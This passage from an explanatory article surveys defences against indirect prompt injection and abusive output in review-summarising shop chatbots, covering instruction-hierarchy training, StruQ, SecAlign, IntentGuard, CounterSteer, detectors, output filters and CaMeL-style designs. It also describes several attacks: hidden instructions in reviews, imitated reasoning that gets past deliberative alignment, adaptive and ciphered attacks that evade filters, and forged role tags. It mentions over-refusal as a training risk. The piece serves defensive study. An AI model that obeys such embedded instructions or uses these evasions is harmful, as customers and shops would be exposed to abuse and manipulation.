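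They then paid 127 people to attack the model and revise their attacks as they went, usually with a bounty of $510 for each combination of model and task type. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the retrained one, even though they averaged 33 attempts per task on the original and 52 on the retrained model. On OpenAI's own fixed set of injections in tool output, resistance rose from 44% to 100%. On a public test, CyberSecEval 2, it rose only from 88% to 91%.

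The retrained model did as well as before in science and mathematics. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model in ordinary chat fell from 71% to 66%, so people would probably like its replies a little less. Over-refusal is the larger risk. Some training tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, and the model fails if it refuses them. Without those tasks, its helpfulness score on sensitive conversations would have been 61% instead of 77%.

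This training also affected the second failure. Guo and colleagues put written safety rules in the system prompt for each category of disallowed content, including harassment, and tested the model on difficult conversations. The rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, and the model remained as helpful as before. They suggest that a user's request to break the rules is another conflict between levels, which the model had learned to resolve. Of these defences, this one comes closest to covering both failures, but the unsafe requests came from users, not documents, and the result for harassment alone could differ from the average.

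Other researchers have added more levels. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (June 2026) uses five and accounts for the severity of violations during training. But a hierarchy doesn't help if the application assigns a review to the wrong level. If a plugin puts the review in the system prompt, a well-trained model should obey any instructions in it.

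### Separate fields for instructions and data

StruQ and SecAlign train a model on input split into two fields, one for instructions and one for data. As Pandya and colleagues explain, StruQ separates the fields with reserved tokens. Its developers train the model on clean examples, in which it follows the instruction, and on attacked ones, in which it should ignore a second instruction in the data field. A filter removes the reserved tokens from incoming text so that nobody can use them to fake the start of a new instruction field.

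StruQ trains the model only on the right reply. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) argue in *SecAlign* that this does too little to discourage the wrong one. A model can write so many different texts that making one more likely barely affects the chance of another. SecAlign therefore trains the model with both a preferred and a rejected reply to the same input.

Chen and colleagues build a training example from two items in a public collection of instructions and answers. In their illustration, the first item's instruction asks for a Python function that does the task in the data field, and the data field says to determine whether a number is prime. They then add a question from a randomly chosen second item, which asks whether dinosaurs exist, to the end of that data field. The preferred reply is the first item's answer, a function that tests for primes, and the rejected reply is the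 second item's answer, that dinosaurs are extinct. Both answers are already in the collection, so nobody has to write new answers or rate them.

Training then minimises

loss = −log σ(β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)]),

where x is the input with the pasted question, y_w is the preferred reply and y_l is the rejected one. π is the model in training, and π_ref is a frozen copy from before training started. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. At the start the two copies are identical, so both logarithms inside the brackets are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose training leaves the preferred reply as likely as before but makes the rejected one e²⁰ (about 500 million) times less likely. The loss is then −log σ(2), or about 0.13. Changes of that size are normal for whole replies. In one experiment, the average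 log probability of the rejected replies was about −140 after StruQ and −300 after SecAlign.

Chen and colleagues tested Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama3-8B-Instruct with an injected instruction to output a harmless phrase. The strongest automated attacks succeeded 89% of the time on Mistral and 97% on Llama3. StruQ reduced these rates to 27% and 45%, and SecAlign reduced them to 1% and 8%. SecAlign did not lower the quality of ordinary replies and changed less than 0.5% of the models' weights, but it requires access to those weights and a few powerful processors.

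Both undefended models obeyed the injections despite their developers' usual training in ethics and safety. Chen and colleagues conclude that this training is separate from training against prompt injection. SecAlign should therefore make a model less likely to accept a reviewer's request for insults, but there is no reason to expect it to make the model less willing to write insults for a user. To keep that willingness low, a developer would still need safeguards during reasoning training like those Kini and colleagues recommend.

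*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) applies the same idea to conflicts between the system prompt and the user. It pairs two text-processing instructions and runs a Python program for each to produce the preferred and rejected replies.

### Defences that use the reasoning trace

In December 2024, OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which teaches a reasoning model a set of written safety rules and trains it to reason about the relevant ones before it answers. If someone asks for an insult, the model should recall the rule on harassment in its reasoning and then refuse. The method therefore mainly addresses toxic output.

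This defence relies on the model to recognise its own reasoning, so an attacker can undermine it by imitating that reasoning. In tests by Ye and colleagues, this attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models, and between 17% and 52% of the time against three GPT-5 models.

A reasoning model can also reason about which instructions take priority. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) describes a method that prompts the model to work out how the system's and user's instructions relate before it answers, and rewards it when a program confirms the answer is right. Guo and colleagues object that the attacks used in this work are fixed and fairly mild, and that the method is more likely to lead to over-refusal.

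*Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (Kang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) presents IntentGuard, which uses the model's reasoning trace without retraining the model. IntentGuard starts the trace with a sentence that leads the model to list the instructions it intends to follow. When the model is about to end the trace, the software makes it review the list in case those intentions have changed. The input begins with a worked example of such a list.

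The software then compares each listed instruction with passages of the input to find where it came from. If an instruction came from external text, the software either alerts the user or masks the passage and runs the model again. At the kettle shop, the model might list "summarise the reviews" and "end with a sentence praising pineapples". The software would trace the second instruction to the fortieth review, mask that part and ask for a new summary. This defence can work even if the model would have followed the injected instruction, as long as the model lists it.

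Kang and colleagues tested this on two reasoning models, using a language model to keep revising the attacks to get past the defence. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, the defence cut the attack success rate from 72.3% to 9.2% for Qwen3-32B and from 73.1% to 10.4% for gpt-oss-20b. Ordinary performance dropped in only one of four settings, from 84% to 81%, and the defence raised no false alarms. The list adds a little text to each trace, and finding the sources takes less than a tenth of a second.

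IntentGuard's weak point is that the model may follow instructions it doesn't list. In the Qwen3-32B test, the model followed 30.2% of all the instructions in its input, including the users' own, and left more than a third of the ones it followed (10.9% of the total) off its list. A hostile review with no instruction in it would also give the model nothing to list, even if its tone affected the summary. Because the software writes part of the trace, a shop can use IntentGuard only if its model provider allows that.

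### Changing the model's internal state

Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, a Microsoft paper from September, edits the hidden states through which a model represents external text. Russinovich first compares pairs of cases that differ only in whether the model follows an embedded instruction. The average difference between their hidden states gives a direction, roughly "treat this as an instruction". While the model reads text from a tool, the software pushes every token's hidden state the other way:

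h′ = ‖h‖ × (h − ασd) / ‖h − ασd‖

Here h is the original hidden state, d is the direction, σ is how much hidden states normally vary along d, and α is the strength of the push. Dividing by the new length and multiplying by the old one keeps the hidden state's length unchanged, so the push only rotates it. The software treats all tool text alike, so it has no detector for an attacker to fool.

Russinovich tested five open models on AgentDojo.

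| Model | Attacks that succeeded, undefended | With CounterSteer | Ordinary performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.5% | 7.9% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.9% | 7.2% | 94.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.9% | 0.6% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.2% | 5.6% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.0% | 5.0% | 100% |

A separate run on gpt-oss-20b compared CounterSteer with cheaper defences.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary performance kept |
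|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | |
| Delimiters | 42.0% | 92.5% |
| Repeating the instruction after the external text | 31.6% | 88.2% |
| A reminder in the prompt | 27.3% | 88.7% |
| CounterSteer | 9.1% | 90.6% |

The experiments are also relevant to role confusion, because Russinovich altered the hidden states directly, which Ye and colleagues had not done. When the edit pushed the hidden states towards the "instruction" direction instead of away from it, the success rate on Llama-3.1-8B rose from 13.5% to 55.8%. This direction represents following instructions, which isn't quite the same as role. Adding a user-versus-tool direction helped on gpt-oss-20b, but the best version for Qwen3-30B didn't use it, so role confusion may matter more in some models than in others.

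CounterSteer reduced the success rate of an attacker that kept rewriting its injections against gpt-oss-20b from 67.3% to 17.5%. It did worst when the attacker changed only a detail of the planned action, such as the value in a form. Attackers found a wording that worked in 13 of 18 such cases, but in only one of 18 when the model had SecAlign training instead. CounterSteer's edit seems less effective against text that doesn't look much like a command.

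For a shop, the quality of the summaries is a bigger worry. In one test on GLM-4.5-Air, the model still did about 94% of its task correctly by exact checks, but a judge model that compared its writing with an undefended run accepted only 27% of it. Russinovich treats the judge's figure as a lower bound, partly because two runs of the same model also differ. Still, a chatbot that summarises reviews works entirely from text that CounterSteer would alter. The edit also covers only text with a tool tag, so it would miss reviews that a plugin had put in the system prompt. Like the other defences against injection, it has mostly been tested against attacks meant to make the model take an action, not insult someone.

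### Why fixed tests overstate protection

Ye and colleagues note that adaptive attacks have defeated many defences that had near-perfect benchmark scores, and Pandya and colleagues demonstrated this on StruQ and SecAlign. A benchmark usually contains attacks that worked on an earlier or undefended model. A new defence can block those particular wordings while similar ones still work. Running the benchmark won't reveal these variants, which an attacker would search for.

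Shi and colleagues, for example, generated thousands of successful attacks and trained Gemini 2.5 on safe replies to them, which they obtained by adding their warning to the prompt. They then tested 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. These succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5. But when they developed new attacks against Gemini 2.5, TAP succeeded 53.6% of the time in an email scenario and 94.6% in the calendar scenario. The scenarios differ from those in the fixed set, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but Shi and colleagues write that they would have overestimated the model's robustness without the second test.

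The improvement from Gemini 2.0 to Gemini 2.5 also depended on the kind of attack. In the calendar scenario, the success rate of a method that adds strings of near-random tokens fell from 98.6% to zero. TAP, which writes ordinary sentences, had succeeded every time on Gemini 2.0, and its success rate fell by only about five points. A test set full of near-random strings would have made Gemini 2.5 look almost immune, although a hostile reviewer is far more likely to write ordinary sentences.

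Adaptive attacks aren't always stronger than non-adaptive ones. Shi and colleagues tested eight defences on Gemini 2.0 against three attack methods, and the adaptive version did at least as well in 16 of the 24 cases. The non-adaptive version worked better in the other eight, perhaps because the defended model gave the attacker misleading feedback. Shi and colleagues recommend testing defences with both.

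### The value of making attacks harder

Shi and colleagues don't expect any training to make a model immune, but they argue that a defence is still useful if it makes attacks slower, more expensive or easier to notice. A highly effective attack on undefended Gemini 2.0 cost less than $10 to develop. Combining defences also helped. When they added the warning after the external text, TAP's success rate against Gemini 2.5 in the calendar scenario fell from 94.6% to 6.2%.

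The paid attackers in the study by Guo and colleagues succeeded in about 1.5% of attempts against the original GPT-5-Mini and 0.4% against the retrained model. If every attempt had the same chance of success, an attacker would need an average of about 67 tries against the original model and 250 against the retrained one. A reviewer can test a wording by posting it and asking the chatbot about the kettle, but a shop would probably notice the strange reviews long before there were 250 of them. Most reviewers can't use the attacks that require access to a model's weights.

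The argument is weaker if attackers share what they find. Shi and colleagues worry most about an attack that works in many settings, because someone can develop it once and use it on many people. If a wording worked on one shop's chatbot, it might work on every shop's chatbot with the same model and plugin, and only its inventor would have needed to make the 250 attempts. Some people also abuse chatbots without weighing whether it is worth the effort, like the Twitter users who took over the remoteli.io bot.

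## Defences built around the model

A shop that rents its model can't retrain it, but it can screen reviews before the model reads them and check replies before customers see them. It can also design the chatbot so that a hostile review can do little harm even if the model follows its instructions.

### Screening reviews before the model reads them

An input detector is a classifier that scores text for signs of an injection. The kettle shop could run one on every new review and withhold suspicious reviews from the chatbot, which then couldn't follow any instructions in them.

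Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, compared several detectors using 18 public datasets of attacks and harmless text.

| Detector | Indirect injections caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | 37.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard | 27.4% | 3.0% |
| ProtectAI's detector | 8% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as a judge | 7.1% | 4.4% |
| Linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7% | 6.8% |

Meta's PromptGuard 2 rarely flagged harmless text but missed more than 60% of the injections. A detector from Deepset caught 99.8% of attacks but flagged 82.4% of harmless texts. The judge's results depended heavily on its instructions. With one wording, it caught 93% of indirect injections but also flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one dataset.

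Fomin's probe needs access to a model's hidden states, so a shop with a rented model would have to run a small open model alongside it just for screening. The probe's results also show that ordinary tests can overstate a detector's accuracy. Its AUROC was 0.996 when the training and test texts came from the same datasets, but fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time, apparently because the probe had partly learned to recognise the datasets. A detector may therefore be less accurate on kettle reviews than advertised.

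Even a low false-alarm rate adds up when the model reads forty reviews at once. If PromptGuard 2 wrongly flagged 0.4% of reviews, independently of one another, the chance of at least one false alarm among the forty would be

1 − 0.996^40 = 0.148, or about 15%.

At ProtectAI's false-positive rate of 4.2%, the chance of the detector flagging at least one of forty harmless reviews would be 82%. The shop therefore shouldn't refuse to answer whenever the detector flags a review. Leaving out the flagged review loses much less, since the model can still summarise the other thirty-nine.

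In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) studied which harmless texts cause false alarms. The best detector they trained scored almost perfectly on an ordinary test, but it flagged 31% of the harmless messages about security, AI and similar subjects from public collections. Raising the threshold didn't solve this, because the detector gave many of these messages very high scores. The main trigger was text phrased like a command. Kettle reviews seldom mention system prompts, but they can contain such text, for example advice to ignore the manual and descale the kettle every month.

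Attackers can also disguise their attacks. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), detectors usually miss fully developed attacks, which now resemble the tricks con artists use on people. A 2025 attack on ChatGPT, written as a colleague's email about a restructuring, worked half the time in testing. To catch it, a detector would have had to recognise that the email was deceptive, often without the necessary context.

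Screening reviews for toxic language wouldn't solve the problem either. In *Efficient Detection of Toxic Prompts in Large Language Models*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024) reached 96% accuracy with a detector for toxic prompts from users. But a screen for reviews could miss a polite request for insults, and it could flag an honest review of a leaking kettle because it is full of swearing.

### Checking the reply

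An output filter scores the model's reply, usually with a smaller model. It suits toxic output unusually well because abuse has to be readable to hurt anyone, so the filter can score the same words the customer would read. A stolen password, by contrast, can leave through a tool call or inside a link while the visible reply looks normal.

The filter also works regardless of what caused the abuse. It could have stopped Grok's imitations of hostile posts, even though those posts contained no injected command for an input detector to find. But it doesn't make the model better at ignoring instructions in reviews. The pineapple line would still pass, as would a false claim that the kettle catches fire.

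Researchers usually report a filter's F1 score, which combines the share of flagged replies that are unsafe with the share of unsafe replies that the filter flags. A perfect score is 100. In the next table, the first two columns of scores come from *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026), a company's report on its own filter. The other two come from *TRACE*, by Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that varied thinking time. *TRACE* tested 18 filters on the output of small reasoning models.

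| Filter | English replies | Replies in 17 languages | Replies in *TRACE* | Reasoning traces in *TRACE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 68.9 | 53.4 | 62.9 | 50.7 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 81.4 | 63.5 | 69.9 | 59.6 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 80.9 | 80.0 | 81.4 | 79.6 |
| Qwen3Guard (4B) | 83.6 | 78.1 | 83.1 | 72.0 |
| YuFeng-XGuard (8B) | | | 86.1 | 84.3 |
| HaloGuard 2.0 (0.8B) | 83.6 | 83.1 | | |

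HaloGuard's two scores are for separate English and multilingual versions, and the 80.0 for gpt-oss-safeguard comes from a slightly different sample. *RealGuard* (2026) ranks Llama Guard 4, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard in the same order on five of the six English tests, so the differences between them are probably real.

Filters with good F1 scores still make many errors. YuFeng-XGuard had the best balance on replies in *TRACE*, but it missed 10.6% of the unsafe ones and flagged 14.8% of the safe ones. HaloGuard missed 30.1% of harmful replies on one of its English tests. These tests also mix harassment and hate with subjects such as weapons and malware, so the scores don't measure how well a filter catches insults.

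Lenin and colleagues tested an early version of their filter on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe. It got only 13.9% of the pairs right, because it had largely learned to classify the prompt instead of the reply. In most training data, harmful replies follow harmful requests, so the label can usually be predicted from the prompt alone. This fault matters especially for indirect injection, where the customer's question is innocent. The filter could easily pass an insult that follows a polite question about a kettle.

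Extra training on matched pairs raised HaloGuard's average score from 72.8 to 83.6. A shop could also avoid the problem by giving an abuse filter the reply without the question. Most insults are recognisable on their own, though a filter often needs the question to tell whether a set of instructions is dangerous.

### Quotations, irony and other languages

Like toxicity scores, output filters can mistake quoted abuse for the model's own. Ordinary software could check whether the offensive words appear in a review, without giving the reviews to a filter that might follow instructions in them. A match wouldn't rule out an attack, because an attacker can write the insult into the review and ask the model to repeat it. The simplest solution may be to have the chatbot paraphrase complaints and never quote swearing.

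Moderation filters can miss toxic text that relies on irony. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including those of OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft. All five let through too much implicit hate speech that contained no slurs. They also flagged too many replies that opposed hate, and often treated words for groups, such as "black", as signs of hatred. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others. An attacker who knows that filters miss implicit hate could ask the model for sarcasm about a group of customers instead of swearing.

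A filter's performance in English is a poor guide to its performance in other languages. WildGuard scored 81.4 on English replies and 63.5 on the 17-language test, although the two tests also contain different material. In *TRACE*, however, 17 of the 18 filters did better on Chinese replies than on English ones. A shop that serves customers in several languages should test its filter in each of them.

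Even the best filters in *TRACE* failed on encoded text. When the experimenters disguised requests with ciphers and similar codes, YuFeng-XGuard's score on replies fell to 35.2. This probably matters less for abuse than for dangerous instructions, since few customers would decode an abusive reply.

### Replies that appear word by word

Most chatbots show a reply while the model is still writing it, which leaves the filter less time. The simplest solution is to hold the whole reply until the filter has checked it. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a filter that checks one sentence-sized chunk at a time. The average reply in the paper has 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and each check takes 36 milliseconds.

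Suppose that the model writes 50 tokens a second, an assumed speed. The reply then takes 160/50 = 3.2 seconds to write. One check at the end brings the total to 3.24 seconds, but the customer sees nothing until then. If the model stops after every chunk and waits for the check, the total is

3.2 + 16 × 0.036 = 3.78 seconds.

If the model writes the next chunk during the check, the total falls back to 3.24 seconds, because a chunk takes 0.2 seconds to write and 0.036 seconds to check. The customer sees the first chunk after about a quarter of a second.

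Other filters score every token as it appears. HaloGuard stops the reply if one token reaches a risk score of 0.975 or two in a row reach 0.70. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) trained the StreamGuard filter to estimate how harmful a reply's likely continuations are, so that it can stop the reply before the harm is explicit. On 813 unsafe replies, its largest version stopped 92.6% in time, stopped 2.5% late and missed 4.9%.

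"In time" here means by the end of the first unsafe sentence. That may be soon enough for a dangerous recipe, since one sentence of it is of little use, but a single insulting sentence harms the customer who reads it. Checking each sentence before showing it therefore works better against abuse than cutting off a reply already on the screen.

The tests also provide little evidence about insults at the end of a normal summary, because in 91% of the replies in that timing test, the first sentence was already unsafe. Lenin and colleagues found the same imbalance in their original training data, where only 2.2% of unsafe replies began with anything safe. They then built examples that turn harmful partway through. For long replies, their filter scores both the beginning and the end so that an attacker can't hide abuse behind a long harmless opening.

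### Twenty toxic replies in a million

Even an accurate filter raises mostly false alarms when abuse is rare. Suppose that the shop's chatbot writes a million replies and that injections make 20 of them toxic. The filter catches 90% of toxic replies and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. All of these numbers are invented. The filter stops 18 toxic replies, misses two and flags

0.005 × 999,980 ≈ 5,000

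harmless ones. If π is the share of replies that are toxic, s the share of those that the filter catches and f its false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

πs / [πs + (1 − π)f] = 18 / 5,018 ≈ 0.36%,

or about one in 279. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 0.5% to about 0.0018%.

A test score can hide this. If half of the replies in a test were toxic, the same filter would have an F1 score of about 94. On the shop's million replies, its F1 score would be below 1 with the same error rates, because almost all of those replies are harmless.

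Published false-alarm rates are often far higher than 0.5%. HaloGuard flagged 4.9% of safe replies in one test, which would mean 49,000 false alarms per million safe replies. But that test contains many difficult cases, and kettle summaries should cause fewer false alarms. The shop could measure its own rate by running the filter on old replies before letting it block anything.

How the shop should handle 5,000 false alarms depends on how much harm each one does. If it blocks every flagged reply and shows the ordinary review page instead, one customer in 200 loses a summary. That seems acceptable for stopping 18 insults. Some shops may lose more summaries than others, however. Filters that react to words for groups of people would block far more summaries for a shop that sells books on Black or gay history.

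Rewriting still gives those customers a summary, and redoing 5,000 replies adds only 0.5% to the number the model has to write. But if the software asks the same model to tone down its reply with the hostile review still in the input, the injection can work again. The second attempt should use only the star ratings, or only reviews that staff have checked.

Human review before the customer sees the reply isn't practical. At one minute per alarm, staff would take about 84 hours to check 5,018 alarms and find 18 toxic replies, and customers won't wait that long. Staff could still check a sample afterwards, especially if the software records which reviews the model had read. False alarms should be scattered across the shop's products, so 18 alarms caused by one hostile review of a kettle would stand out. A furious customer's review that the chatbot keeps quoting would also cause a cluster, but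 staff would need only a minute to recognise it.

### Separating the plan from the reading

Because filters can always make mistakes, some researchers try to limit what an injection can do even when the model follows it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that untrusted text should never be able to trigger a harmful action.

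In the plan-then-execute design, the model chooses its actions before it reads any untrusted text. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, it plans to read the calendar and then write one email to the boss. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can't add a third step. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends this design but calls it "no panacea" and advises developers to combine it with other controls.

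In 2023, Willison proposed a stricter separation using two models. A privileged model plans and can use tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes instead to a quarantined model without tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answer under a label, and the privileged model can use that label to specify where the software sends the answer, without seeing it.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes this further by having the privileged model write a computer program. For the kettle shop, the program might be:

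```
reviews = get_reviews(kettle)
summary = LLM("summarise these reviews", reviews)
show(customer, summary)
```

The privileged model writes these lines after it reads the customer's question but before the software fetches any reviews. The software then runs the lines in order. It fetches the forty reviews, passes them to a quarantined model, stores the result as "summary" and shows it to the customer. The program also shows which values come from strangers' text, which could help the software decide when to ask a person for confirmation.

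If the fortieth review asks the chatbot to email the customer's address to a stranger, nothing happens, because the program contains no line that sends email. But if the review asks for insults, the quarantined model may write them into the summary, and the last line will display them even though the program has run as planned.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that the design in the calendar example can't prevent an injection from changing the content of the email to the boss. Such designs protect the choice of actions, but an attacker who wants abusive output only needs to control the wording of an action the user requested.

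Another design in the same paper also restricts the wording. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a program that summarises product reviews, much like the kettle chatbot. A separate model call reads each review and may return only fixed categories, such as "good price" or "easy to use". Ordinary software then counts the results. The hostile review can still get its kettle listed under every category, as a dishonest positive review could, but it can't pass on an insult because no category contains one.

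The shop could turn the counts into sentences with a template, or let a model write them without access to the reviews. The summary would lose some detail, since a customer would learn about the loose lid only if somebody had thought of a category for lids. A model could reduce this problem by proposing categories for each type of product before it reads any reviews. Writing summaries from counts is probably the strongest protection against injected abuse for a shop that wants review summaries, although the paper doesn't report an experiment with it.

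### Reasoning traces and conversation history

If the shop displays reasoning traces, it has to filter both the traces and the final replies, and the traces are harder to filter. On average, the filters in *TRACE* scored 66.3 on traces and 70.5 on final replies. Earlier tests also found traces less safe than answers, and customers have little use for the reasoning behind a kettle summary, so hiding traces is the sensible default. *Prompt injection*, from the documentation for OpenClaw, which runs AI agents in chat apps, advises developers to keep reasoning output off in public rooms.

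Developers could also scan hidden traces and block the reply whenever a trace looks unsafe, but this would discard good summaries whose traces mentioned an insult only to reject it. Scanned traces seem more useful as a record that helps staff find which review set off an alarm.

The shop should keep the conversation history on its own server, because visitors can forge a history that their browser sends back. Among the 17 plugins that Kaya and colleagues studied, some store the history on the website's server or with the plugin's provider. Others use the model provider's storage feature or a continuous connection that keeps track of the conversation. A plugin that must leave the history in the browser could add a cryptographic signature so that the server can reject altered messages. These measures stop users from forging messages but don't protect against hostile reviews. The server can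 delete reviews from the history after each answer, so that an injection from one question doesn't remain in the input for the next.

### Keeping unvetted text out

A chatbot that answers questions about delivery and returns does not need reviews, so the shop can leave them out of the text the chatbot searches and let customers read them on the product page. In their case study of a customer service chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues assume that developers have done this, and they consider the remaining risk of injection from stored text low. Kaya and colleagues found that some of the shops they examined had not excluded reviews. They built a prototype that separates visitors' comments from the rest of a web page, which would help shops whose plugins collect everything at once.

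If the chatbot does need reviews, the shop could hold new ones until a person or a detector checks them. OpenClaw's documentation suggests similar limits for group chats, where the agent can ignore messages that don't mention it. OpenClaw also removes text that imitates the role tags of common open models. This stops an attacker from faking a tag, but Ye and colleagues' results suggest that style alone can still make text pass for a user's command.

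The same documentation recommends having a reader agent without tools summarise untrusted text for the main agent. This protects the tools in the same way as a quarantined model, but the summary can still contain abuse or a new instruction for the main agent.

### Limits on public posting

Abuse does more damage when a chatbot publishes it under a company's name, as the remoteli.io bot and Grok did. A shop whose chatbot answers reviews in public could have a person approve every answer. This is more practical than checking private chats, because there are fewer answers and nobody is waiting for them. Since the answers don't have to appear immediately, the filter can also check each one as a whole.

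If a bot posts too often for that, the software could pause it when alarms rise suddenly. If a bot posts 1,000 replies an hour and the filter wrongly flags 0.5% of them, staff should expect about five false alarms an hour. Fifty alarms would suggest an attack or a bad update. An automatic pause might have ended Grok's July 2025 episode much sooner.

OpenAI's more general advice, from March 2026, is that developers should assume some manipulation will succeed and limit what it can achieve. OpenAI compares an AI agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. Dishonest customers will sometimes fool the worker, so the company's software caps the refunds. OpenAI advises developers to ask what limits a person in the same job would work under, and to apply those limits to the agent.

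OpenAI also says an attack needs a source, which lets the attacker influence the model, and a sink, which is a capability the attacker can misuse. For ChatGPT, the sink is often a link that could carry private information to a stranger. The software blocks any such transfer it detects or asks the user to confirm it.

With abusive output, the sink is the reply itself. A chatbot that can't reply is useless, so the shop can only restrict what the reply contains and who sees it. A new human employee would probably not post in the company's name without approval, and customers would have a way to complain. A button for reporting a reply would give the shop a similar check, provided the software saves the reviews the model was given for that reply.

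### Matching defences to failures

The table covers defences inside the model or its prompt as well as those around it.

| Defence | Where | Failure it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in the prompt | In | Obeying reviews, and writing abuse if the warning forbids it | Attacks that the model doesn't recognise |
| Spotlighting | In | Obeying reviews | Stronger attacks, and abuse on request |
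| Instruction-hierarchy training | In | Mainly obeying reviews | Reviews that a plugin puts in the system prompt |
| StruQ and SecAlign | In | Obeying reviews | Adaptive attacks, and abuse on request |
| Deliberative alignment | In | Writing abuse | Imitated reasoning, and harmless injected requests |
| IntentGuard | In | Obeying reviews | Instructions that the model follows without listing them |
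| CounterSteer | In | Obeying reviews | Reviews outside the tool tag, and possibly worse summaries |
| Input detector | Around | Obeying reviews | Disguised attacks, and false alarms on honest reviews |
| Output filter | Around | Abuse reaching the customer, whatever its cause | Sarcasm, false claims and hidden adverts |
| Plan-then-execute and CaMeL | Around | Unplanned actions after a model obeys a review | The wording of the summary |
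| Fixed categories for reviews | Around | Both failures, since no free text gets through | Dishonest ratings, and lost detail |
| Hidden reasoning traces | Around | Abuse in the trace reaching the customer | Abuse in the reply, and actions during thinking |
| History on the server | Around | Forged messages from users | Hostile reviews |
| Leaving out unvetted text | Around | Obeying reviews | Attacks that pass the vetting, and questions that need reviews |
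| Approval before public posts | Around | Abuse reaching the public | Private replies, and mistakes by tired staff |
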